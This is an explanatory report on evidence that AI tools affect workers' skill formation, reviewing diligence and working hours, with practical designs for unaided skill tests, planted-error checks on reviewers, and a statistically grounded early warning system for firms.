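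*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who then had to work without it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) puts the drop in performance at about 0.42 standard deviations, concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

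AI caused this drop, but ten minutes is too short a time for people to forget arithmetic. Liu and colleagues suggest that people persist less because AI leads them to expect immediate answers. A firm that took away its AI tool and tested its staff the same morning might see a similar drop and mistake it for lost skill.

### Evidence of missing learning

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT could help 573 consultants at Boston Consulting Group do data science, which was not part of their job. They randomly gave some of the consultants ChatGPT, then based on GPT-4, and 20 minutes of training in it. The others got training in Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and similar resources. Each consultant attempted two of three 90-minute tasks. Those with ChatGPT scored 49 points higher on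 coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction, on a scale based on the performance of professional data scientists.

Afterwards, everyone answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and those who had used it did no better than the rest. Most participants had never coded, so this is evidence of a lack of learning rather than a loss of skill. The ChatGPT users may still have learned something, since the control group had practised on the same tasks and may have learned from them too. Only 487 of the 986 consultants who enrolled submitted work on the tasks, so dropouts may have affected the comparison. The ChatGPT users were also worse at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve, which is worrying if they are expected to check its work.

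In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that programmers learned less when they used AI. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. A random half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored about 4 points lower out of 27 (0.74 standard deviations). They had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

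With 26 people in each group, the interval around that difference runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, so the loss of learning could be slight or very large. The difference was largest on debugging questions. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them to debug.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz and took 22 minutes over the tasks, while the four who had it write all their code averaged 39% and took 19.5 minutes. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the better scorers may just have been more interested in learning. A firm could test whether the way of working makes a difference by telling a random half of its trainees to attempt each task for ten minutes before they ask AI for help.

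In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had asked AI for help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had never asked. The difference may not be an effect of using AI, because weaker solvers may have asked for help more often.

### Studies that found no loss

In other experiments, people who used AI understood at least as much afterward as people who worked without it. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues randomly gave some of 673 German IT apprentices access to ChatGPT for three tasks, two of them deliberately beyond their training. AI raised their scores by 26 to 44 percentage points. After each task, the apprentices answered four comprehension questions without AI. Those who had used it did no worse than the others, and did better on several tasks.

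The result is strong evidence against an immediate loss of comprehension in this setting. But the questions were about the task the apprentices had just done, so they did not test whether anyone could do a similar task alone the following month. The control group also had no internet access, which matches the apprentices' exams but not a normal office, where people without AI can still look things up. AI also made apprentices more likely to attempt the hardest tasks, which may have helped them understand the material.

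*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* used a similar test with 1,174 adults in Argentina. They answered an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, then answered three questions about the problem without AI. On the email, AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated people and 0.83 among the more educated. On the unaided questions, the gains from having used AI on the email were only 0.17 and 0.07, the second not statistically significant. The researchers call this "carry over" rather than learning, because nobody had to solve a new problem.

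Among people who got a lot of help from AI, those who spent longer on the email did much better on the questions than those who rushed. The two groups' emails were about equally good, so a manager who read only the emails could not have told the groups apart.

Delaying the test gives a better measure of what people have learned. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 211 students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with AI and some without. Those with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher on a second test a week later. Students who had AI write for them submitted better essays in the first session, but had no such advantage when they wrote unaided a week later.

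Time pressure may help explain why these results differ from Shen and Tamkin's. The students could finish early, but those with AI spent as long learning, on average, as those without it, and most used it to explain things. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could. An office that rewards speed may see less learning than one that gives trainees time to ask questions, although nobody has tested this directly.

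### Three months with patent lawyers

Most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* (2026) summarizes a trial that followed 133 practising patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Researchers randomly gave 90 of them an AI drafting assistant. With AI, the lawyers' drafts were 0.34 standard deviations better after about ten days and 0.38 standard deviations better after about 90 days. Junior lawyers gained the most.

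Everyone then corrected an error-filled patent application without AI, and lawyers from another firm graded the results without knowing who had used the tool earlier. Those who had used it scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on average, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). The gain was 0.45 for lawyers with at least seven years' experience, while junior lawyers did not improve on average and their scores varied more. David Autor, the economist who worked on the trial with six Google employees, called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, 2026).

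The evidence about junior lawyers is much too thin to support such a general claim. According to Park (2026), in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, only 24 of them took the unaided test, including seven from the control group. Before any adjustment, the standard error of the difference between 17 people and seven is √(1/17 + 1/7), or about 0.45 standard deviations. The trial could easily have missed a gain or loss of half a standard deviation among junior lawyers. By the same rough calculation, the gap between juniors and seniors has a standard error of about 0.5, larger than the gap itself.

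The average result is more informative because it is evidence against widespread deskilling over three months, at least among lawyers who were already skilled. Google paid for the trial and supplied the tool, but the blind grading makes it less likely that Google's interest in the outcome affected the scores.

### Running an unaided test

1. *Choose skills that will still matter.* These are the ones staff need when the tool is missing, or need in order to check it. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because anyone can fix a syntax error with a quick search, and tested debugging, code reading and concepts instead. A policy office might test whether people can find the weak step in an argument.
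2. *Write at least two equivalent versions.* A random half of the staff take version A before the rollout and B afterwards, and the other half do the reverse. If B turns out to be 6 points harder, it lowers half the scores in each round and the error cancels out. Try out the questions first. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, people found answers by scrolling back to other questions.
3. *Test before the rollout.* An organization that already uses AI can still start now, but it will only detect later changes.
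4. *Keep a comparison group,* such as teams that are waiting for the tool, and test it on the same schedule.
5. *Draw the dates at random.* A session of about 45 minutes each quarter is enough for many jobs. Random dates stop people from revising beforehand or choosing a quiet day. Use old cases with known answers, so that no customer gets worse service because of the test.
6. *Include new problems,* and test some of them at least a week after people have practised. Otherwise the test may only measure what they remember from the last task.
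7. *Report newcomers and experts separately.* If three-quarters of the staff are experts who gain 4 points and the rest are newcomers who fall 8 points behind, the average is still a gain of 1 point.

Small declines take many people to detect. Detecting a fall of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 180 people in each group (16 / 0.3²). If scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, about 90 in each group are enough.

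If everyone already uses AI, the firm could instead ask a random half of its staff to work without it for half a day each week. After six months, it could give all staff the same test without AI and compare the two groups' scores. This would show whether practice without AI restores or protects skill, but not how much skill staff have already lost from using it.

### Practice effects, low effort and fairness

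People get better at tests by taking them, which can hide a decline. If the average score rises from 70 to 73 among AI users but from 70 to 78 in the comparison group on the same tests, the users have fallen 5 points behind even though their own average rose.

*Low effort* has the opposite effect. People who resent losing the tool, or have got used to quick answers, may leave questions blank. Recording attempts as well as correct answers helps to show this. For example, a team might answer all 20 questions at baseline and get 16 right, but a year later attempt only 14 and get 11 right. Its score would fall from 80% to 55%, while its accuracy on the questions attempted would barely change, from 80% to 79%. The team would probably have become less persistent, though it might also have skipped the questions it could no longer answer. Paying a random half of the staff a small amount for correct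 answers would help to separate these explanations.

A skill may also be rusty without being lost. The firm can give people an hour of practice and then test them again. If most of the decline disappears, an occasional refresher may be all they need.

Some people will use AI even when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of participants used it when they weren't supposed to, and in the second about 25% did, despite explicit warnings. Testing staff in a supervised room, on computers that can't reach AI tools, is more reliable than telling them not to use AI and less intrusive than recording their screens at their desks.

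Staff have good reason to fear a test that exposes what they can't do. The firm should run it in paid time, and its promise to keep evaluation data out of appraisals should cover the scores. Each person can see their own score privately. People who rely on software for dictation, translation or help with dyslexia should keep it, unless the test covers the skill that the software replaces. Without it, their scores would reflect a disability or a second language instead of deskilling.

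### Planting errors

A planted-error test measures whether reviewers still catch the AI tool's mistakes. The firm takes AI-written documents that someone has carefully checked, inserts errors of the kind the tool makes, and mixes the documents into reviewers' normal work. Good errors to plant are a wrong figure in a fluent sentence, a source that doesn't support the claim, or a missing exception to a rule. Spelling mistakes are a poor choice because AI rarely makes them.

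Staff should know that the firm plants errors, but not when or where. Someone outside the review team keeps a list of the planted errors and removes each one before its document goes out. The errors should also be rare. If a reviewer normally comes across one error in 50 documents and the test puts one in every five, they will soon start reading more carefully than usual.

Take a firm whose reviewers catch 90% of 200 planted errors at baseline and 80% of another 200 a year later. If each error is an independent observation, then:

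standard error = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 points

fall in standard errors = 10 / 3.5 = 2.8

The 95% interval runs from about 3 to 17 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

But the errors aren't independent if the same few people reviewed all of them. One careless reviewer can miss many errors, so 20 errors reviewed by one person provide less information than 20 reviewed by different people. The correction is the same as in a trial that randomizes teams. With *m* errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same reviewer, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.1).

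| Reviewers in each round | Errors per reviewer | Standard error | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3.5 points | 2.8 |
| 40 | 5 | 4.2 points | 2.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 6.0 points | 1.7 |
| 4 | 50 | 8.6 points | 1.2 |

With ten reviewers, the interval runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the firm can no longer rule out that nothing has changed. Adding reviewers narrows the interval much more than giving each reviewer more errors to find.

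The table assumes that different people take part each year. If the same ten people take part both years, the firm should average each person's change instead. If those changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is 15 / √10, or 4.7 points, and the average fall is 2.1 standard errors. With only ten people, a fall must be about 2.3 standard errors to be statistically significant, so this result would be suggestive but not conclusive. If all ten reviewers check documents with the same 20 errors, a few unusually hard errors in the second year will lower everyone's score, so the firm should swap versions here too.

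The share of errors caught is also misleading by itself, because a reviewer could catch them all by objecting to every sentence. The firm should therefore count false alarms, which are objections to passages that were correct. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, combines the two rates into a measure of how well someone can tell errors from correct passages:

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of correct passages flagged)

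Here *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. If reviewers caught 90% of errors at baseline and wrongly flagged 20% of correct passages, *d′* was 1.28 + 0.84, or 2.12. If they now catch 80% and flag 10%, *d′* is 0.84 + 1.28, again 2.12. The reviewers can tell good work from bad as well as before, but they have become more trusting. Reminding them of the harm a missed error can do might help more than retraining them in the subject, which would probably do little good.

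As models improve, their mistakes become rarer and may become harder to spot. The firm should keep some errors of the original types in the test, so that results stay comparable over time, and add types that recent versions of the tool have produced.

### When losing a skill is acceptable

Many skills aren't worth protecting. Few offices would pay accountants to practise long division, and remembering the exact syntax of a programming language may soon matter as little. The tool that replaces a skill doesn't have to be perfectly reliable, as long as staff can wait for it to return or switch to another. When Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, its other models kept working, so people who had used it still had access to AI.

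For ordinary work, the firm can compare the output it would lose if a skill declined with the output it would give up to maintain that skill. If AI is unavailable for five days a year, and staff have become 20% less productive without it than they used to be, the firm loses about one day's output per person each year. Practicing without AI for half a day each month would take six days a year. If AI raises output by 20%, staff would produce a sixth less on each of those days, so the practice would also lose about one day's output per person. On these numbers, even if the practice preserved the skill completely, it would save only about as much output as it lost.

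When a single failure could be disastrous, the firm should set a minimum standard for unaided work and test people against it, as airlines do with pilots. A doctor who must finish an operation after the software crashes can't wait until the next day, and a yearly average barely reflects the harm to that patient.

Losing a skill also matters when staff need it to supervise the tool. Always having the tool available doesn't solve this, because staff need the skill to catch the tool's own mistakes. A lawyer who can no longer draft a patent claim may be fine, but one who can't see that a claim is too narrow won't know when to reject the AI's version. A second AI model might catch some of these errors, though it may be prone to the same ones.

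A firm should also ask where its next experts will come from. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that AI may remove the conditions in which an entire generation would have built expertise. The patent trial is too small to settle whether this is happening. But even if senior staff keep all their skills, a firm can still run short of people to replace them, and testing only experienced staff would not reveal that risk.

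## Building an early warning system

Staff go on using the tool after a trial ends, and some harms take longer to develop than any trial lasts. An early warning system is a small set of measures that a firm tracks after the rollout, with an agreed response to each. It should reveal harms before they reach customers or become hard to reverse.

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of a complete early warning system for AI at work, though there is some evidence for the individual parts a firm might combine. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) proposes measuring workers' skill from tasks they do without AI, and from cases where the tool fails and a person has to take over. These measurements could be one part of a warning system, but the paper proposes them for estimating a mathematical model, not for warning a particular firm.

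### What to watch

For each harm, the firm needs to track an early sign and a later, more convincing one, because the early sign may have an innocent explanation. It also needs a named person with the authority to respond.

| Harm | Early sign | Later sign | Data source | How often | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Staff almost never do the task by hand | Scores on unaided tests fall further than in a comparison group | Short survey; tests | Monthly; quarterly | Head of the profession |
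| Juniors who don't learn | Juniors can't explain to a supervisor how they reached a result | They score below earlier recruits with the same time in the job | Supervisors' notes; tests | Monthly; twice a year | Head of training |
| Uncritical acceptance | More approvals without a comment or correction | Reviewers miss more planted errors | Review records; planted errors | Monthly; quarterly | Head of review |
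| Hidden rework | Staff spend more time repairing colleagues' AI-assisted work | More cases reopen, and more defects appear within 90 days | Time logs; case records | One week a month; monthly | Operations manager |
| Longer hours | More work in the evenings and at weekends | Total hours stay higher for two quarters | Survey; working-time records for whole teams | Monthly; quarterly | Department director |
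| Strain | Fewer people feel rested when they start work | Sick leave and resignations rise | Anonymous survey; personnel records | Monthly; quarterly | Head of personnel |

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21% as the load on each reviewer doubled. Such a drop is an early sign of uncritical acceptance. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes, a later sign, didn't rise, so a firm watching only reversals would have seen no problem.

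Quality may not have fallen, since automated review had taken over much of the checking. But counting reversed changes misses faults that nobody has found yet, and the researchers treat the figures only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They advise firms to set targets for how much work people review and how thoroughly, and to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer.

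Staff may not recognize harm even when they see it. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes people who used AI to plan patients' treatment and became less sharp at planning and checking by hand. The paper calls such harms "asymptomatic" because faster planning hid them from the organization. In group discussions, participants recalled near-misses they had never connected with losing skill.

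### Whether AI makes work more intense

Longer hours are easy to mistake for higher productivity. If output per person rises by 10% and hours rise by 8%, output per hour rises by less than 2%.

Ranganathan and Ye (2026), in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, describe how AI can intensify work without any pressure from managers. They spent eight months in 2025 studying an American technology company with about 200 employees. They observed work two days a week, followed internal messages and held more than 40 interviews. The company paid for AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them.

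Employees took on work that others used to do. Product managers and designers began writing code, and engineers then had to review it, finish it and coach the people who had written it. Engineers gave much of this help in chat messages and quick visits to someone's desk, so it would not appear in any record of finished work. People sent prompts during lunch, in meetings and just before they left their desks, and ran several AI tasks at once. As everyone got faster, they came to expect more speed from one another. Several said they felt more productive but no less busy.

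The study is good evidence of how AI can intensify work, but it can't show how common or how large the effect is. It covers one company, has no comparison group without AI, and its published account gives no figures for hours worked.

Software records provide figures, but these are hard to interpret. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) covers an analysis of 9,140 workers at 467 companies by ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring work. AI users' working days spanned 8.4 to 9.1 hours on average, compared with 7.6 hours for non-users. These spans may include breaks, and people who already worked long days may have been more likely to adopt AI.

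Timestamps can exaggerate an increase in working time. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%, and developers' active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month. But each extra pull request adds a timestamp, so someone who works 20 days a month and used to leave a record on 14 of them will seem to work more days just by producing more. An agent that finishes a job at midnight may also leave a record while its user is asleep.

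In the Microsoft 365 Copilot experiment, by contrast, Dillon and colleagues found that workers who used the assistant did less work outside regular hours. This is stronger evidence than ActivTrak's comparison because the experiment randomized access, although it tested an early assistant and not today's agents. In the survey behind *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, users' working time fell by an average of 3.8%, though about half reported almost no change and a small group reported working longer. But *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) links AI to longer workdays across many employers.

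A firm therefore can't assume that its staff are or aren't overworked, and it should measure strain in more than one way. In another ActivTrak report, the share of employees at risk of burnout fell to 5% while productive hours on Saturdays rose by 46%. A firm that tracked only one of these figures would have missed evidence pointing the other way.

### How airlines check manual flying

Airlines have faced the problem of lost skill for decades. At three large airlines, pilots flew by hand for less than five minutes of an average flight, according to RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a safety notice from a regional aviation group for the Americas. Yet pilots have to take over at once if the automation fails.

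American airlines must retrain every pilot in a simulator. The rule, published in eCFR's *Pilots*, covers manual departures and arrivals, slow flight, and flying by hand when airspeed readings are unreliable. Pilots must repeat these exercises at least every 24 months and practise recovering from a bounced landing at least every 36 months.

Regulators also recommend practice on ordinary flights. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a non-binding bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), advises airlines to choose suitable occasions based on weather, traffic and workload. It then advises them to use flight data to see whether pilots are straying further from the intended path, and to adjust the policy.

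*Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), warns that pilots know many of the standard manual exercises so well that good results may not reflect their underlying skill. The FAA recommends adding unexpected situations. Similarly, a policy office could ask staff to write a briefing without AI and tell them halfway through that a key figure is wrong. The FAA also advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. No such evidence exists for office work, so a firm should treat any amount of practice it chooses as a guess to revise.

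An older audit shows how such a system can fall short. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that only two of nine airlines analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. One pilot who evaluated other pilots said that most switched it on as soon as they could during graded tests, to avoid mistakes. The audit also cites a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots. Most said they regularly flew by hand at lower altitudes, but the group's average scores on manual manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale where the standard was 4.

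The FAA advised airlines in 2013 to encourage manual flying, but three years later it hadn't determined whether they had done so. Airlines have since had to adopt the simulator exercises. Recurrent checks are therefore an established practice, though these documents don't show how much skill the checks preserve. An office has a harder task than an airline because its AI tools change much faster than aircraft.

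### The false-alarm problem

A firm that measures more things in more teams will have more false alarms. Suppose it tracks the 12 signs in the table in each of 40 teams and, for simplicity, treats them all as monthly. That gives 480 readings a month. For each sign, the firm calculates each team's usual level and how much it normally varies.

If an alarm goes off whenever a reading is among the most unusual 5%, about two standard deviations from its usual level, then a month in which nothing is wrong produces:

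480 × 0.05 = 24 false alarms

Chance alone takes a reading more than three standard deviations from its usual level only 0.27% of the time, so a threshold there produces:

480 × 0.0027 = 1.3 false alarms

(Both counts include unusually good readings, which can be a sign of gaming.)

Twenty-four false alarms a month would soon make the system useless. If each took 20 hours to investigate, they would occupy three full-time people. If real problems set off two more alarms a month, 12 of every 13 alarms would still be false, and managers would learn to ignore them all.

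But the stricter threshold often misses real changes. Suppose reviewers become less careful, and the share of approvals without a comment rises by two standard deviations and stays there. The monthly share will cross the 5% threshold in about 52% of months but the three-standard-deviation threshold in only 16%. The average wait for an alarm rises from two months to more than six. For a change half as large, the average wait with the stricter threshold is nearly four years.

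The firm can do better by requiring confirmation. The table assumes that a harm moves both its signs by two standard deviations, and that the signs otherwise vary independently of each other and from month to month.

| What sets off an alarm | False alarms a month | Chance of catching the harm within three months |
|---|---|---|
| Any reading past the 5% threshold | 24 | 99% |
| Any reading past three standard deviations | 1.3 | 65% |
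| The same reading past the 5% threshold in two successive months, in the same direction | 0.6 | 63% |
| Both signs of one harm past the 5% threshold in the same month, in the same direction | 0.3 | 61% |

Requiring confirmation catches almost as many harms as the three-standard-deviation threshold, with at most half the false alarms. The advantage shrinks if the signs move together for reasons unrelated to harm. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two signs of each harm, the last rule produces about 2.2 false alarms a month instead of 0.3. It is therefore best to take the two signs from different sources, such as a survey and case records. Waiting for a sign to appear two months in a row also helps little if a busy season lasts three months.

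The Polish colonoscopy study shows why a second sign is useful. After the AI tool arrived, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of the examinations they did without it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the study included only 19 doctors, so it could have missed a real fall in those two measures. The right response for a hospital would have been to investigate rather than withdraw the tool or dismiss the result.

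### Comparing with people who are not affected

A comparison group prevents many false alarms that adjusting a threshold can't. If weekend work rises by 3 percentage points in teams with a new AI agent and by 2 in similar teams still waiting for it, the agent probably accounts for only 1 point of the increase. The firm should set its thresholds on the difference between the groups, so that a busy month doesn't set off alarms everywhere.

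Once every team has the tool, the firm can still get a comparison for skill by having a few hundred randomly chosen people work regular half-days without AI. These half-days would hardly affect working hours or strain, so to measure the tool's effect on those, the firm has to delay each major new tool for a random group of teams.

### Agreeing the response in advance

Managers who have promised their superiors a productivity gain have a reason to explain away bad news. The firm should therefore write down each trigger and response before it sees any data:

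1. *One reading crosses the 5% threshold.* An analyst checks for errors, such as a change in what the software logs. Nobody else has to do anything.
2. *Two related signs cross it together, or one crosses it two months running.* The person named in the table investigates within ten working days.
3. *The investigation confirms harm, or a single serious incident occurs.* That person must act, and has the power to stop the use of AI for the task. One false statement that costs a customer money is enough, whatever the averages show.

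A written trigger for uncritical acceptance might be that approvals without comment cross the threshold two months in a row. The head of review would then have someone reread 40 recently approved documents. If three or more contained a serious error, a second person would have to read every document of that type until reviewers again caught as many planted errors as before. If 2% of documents normally contain a serious error, about one sample in 20 would contain three or more by chance. If the true rate has risen to 10%, the sample has a 78% chance of containing three or more.

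If employees are working longer hours, the organization has to change their workload. Ranganathan and Ye think that asking employees to regulate themselves won't work. They suggest protected breaks from notifications, short pauses before major decisions, and regular time with colleagues, though they haven't tested these. A director could also postpone deadlines, or stop people from taking on tasks that other teams then have to fix.

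Some harms will never show up in figures, so staff also need a confidential way to report them. Someone outside the management line should receive the reports, remove identifying details, and tell everyone each month what the firm has changed as a result. Questions about concrete events, such as "Did you nearly send out an AI error this month?", help because people may not think of a near-miss as a sign of lost skill. The number of reports is a poor indicator of harm, since it may rise because people trust the channel more.

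### Two versions and what they cost

Few organizations publish how much staff time their monitoring takes. The FAA does so for its *SAFO Survey for Training*, a questionnaire about manual flying, which it puts at 108 hours (324 responses of 20 minutes each). The table estimates staff time the same way for two imaginary firms and values it at $75 an hour. The numbers are rough assumptions that a firm should replace with its own.

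| Hours a year | Firm of 100 | Firm of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Short monthly survey | 40 (everyone, 2 minutes) | 1,500 (a random quarter of staff, 3 minutes) |
| Unaided tests, 45 minutes each | 45 (30 people, twice a year) | 3,000 (1,000 people, every quarter) |
| Checks on reviewers | 120 (a second reader for 20 approved pieces a month) | 1,800 (100 planted errors a month) |
| Reviewers' time logs | None | 2,000 (1,000 reviewers, 10 minutes a month) |
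| Skill comparison group | None | 6,400 (output lost by 200 people working without AI for half a day a week) |
| Running the system and the reporting channel | 84 (7 hours a month) | 8,000 (four full-time staff) |
| Investigating alarms | 24 (six a year) | 720 (three a month) |
| *Total hours* | 313 | 23,420 |
| *Cost* | About $23,500, or $235 per employee | About $1.76 million, or $176 per employee |

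These figures leave out software, the initial setup and the cost of delaying new tools. The estimate of lost output assumes that AI makes people 20% more productive.

The smaller firm would track four firm-wide measures each month: evening work, time spent repairing colleagues' work, how rested people feel, and serious errors found by the second reader. Four readings a month at the 5% threshold produce only two or three false alarms a year, so the firm doesn't need a stricter rule. But it is too small for a useful comparison group. Even if AI were the only thing that had changed, testing the same 30 people twice could reliably detect only a fall of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The firm's confidential channel could be an outside adviser or a trusted colleague who manages no staff.

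The larger firm could divide its staff into 40 units of about 250 and use the confirmation rules above. It would still have to combine test results across units, because testing 1,000 people a quarter covers only 25 in each unit.

### Objections

Even the small version costs $235 per employee, about two-thirds the price of a $360 office licence. Where mistakes do little damage and customers notice them within days, a firm could reasonably keep only the survey, the reporting channel and its usual complaint figures. The full set makes more sense where errors stay hidden for months or staff must be able to take over from the tool. Even then, a firm can start by monitoring the harm it would find hardest to reverse.

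Surveillance is a more serious worry, because a system meant to protect staff could add to their strain. The firm can reduce this risk by reporting only on groups, keeping the data out of appraisals and staying within the legal limits on monitoring. Records of working hours are the most intrusive part. If staff still object after being consulted, the firm should drop those records and rely on the survey, which will be less precise but may get more honest answers.

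*The signals may come too slowly.* A firm that tests skill every quarter and waits for a second result needs at least six months to confirm a decline, and juniors may take years to fall visibly behind. Early signs are meant to give faster warning, but nobody has shown that doing less office work by hand predicts lower scores later. A firm can still respond to an early sign with something small and easy to undo, such as a weekly exercise without AI, and save larger measures for confirmed harm. After two years, it can check which early signs came before later ones and drop the rest.

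*AI tools may change faster than the measures do.* A new model can make last year's planted errors too easy to catch, or halve the number of prompts people send even though their work hasn't changed. Signs that describe people and results, such as unaided skill, reopened cases and hours worked, should be less affected by such changes than counts of AI use. The firm should review the other signs whenever it adopts a major new model, and run the old and new versions of any sign it revises side by side for a few months. It should also drop signs that no longer lead to action. Cutting the list from 12 to eight would reduce the number of readings that pass the 5% threshold by chance from 24 a month to 16.
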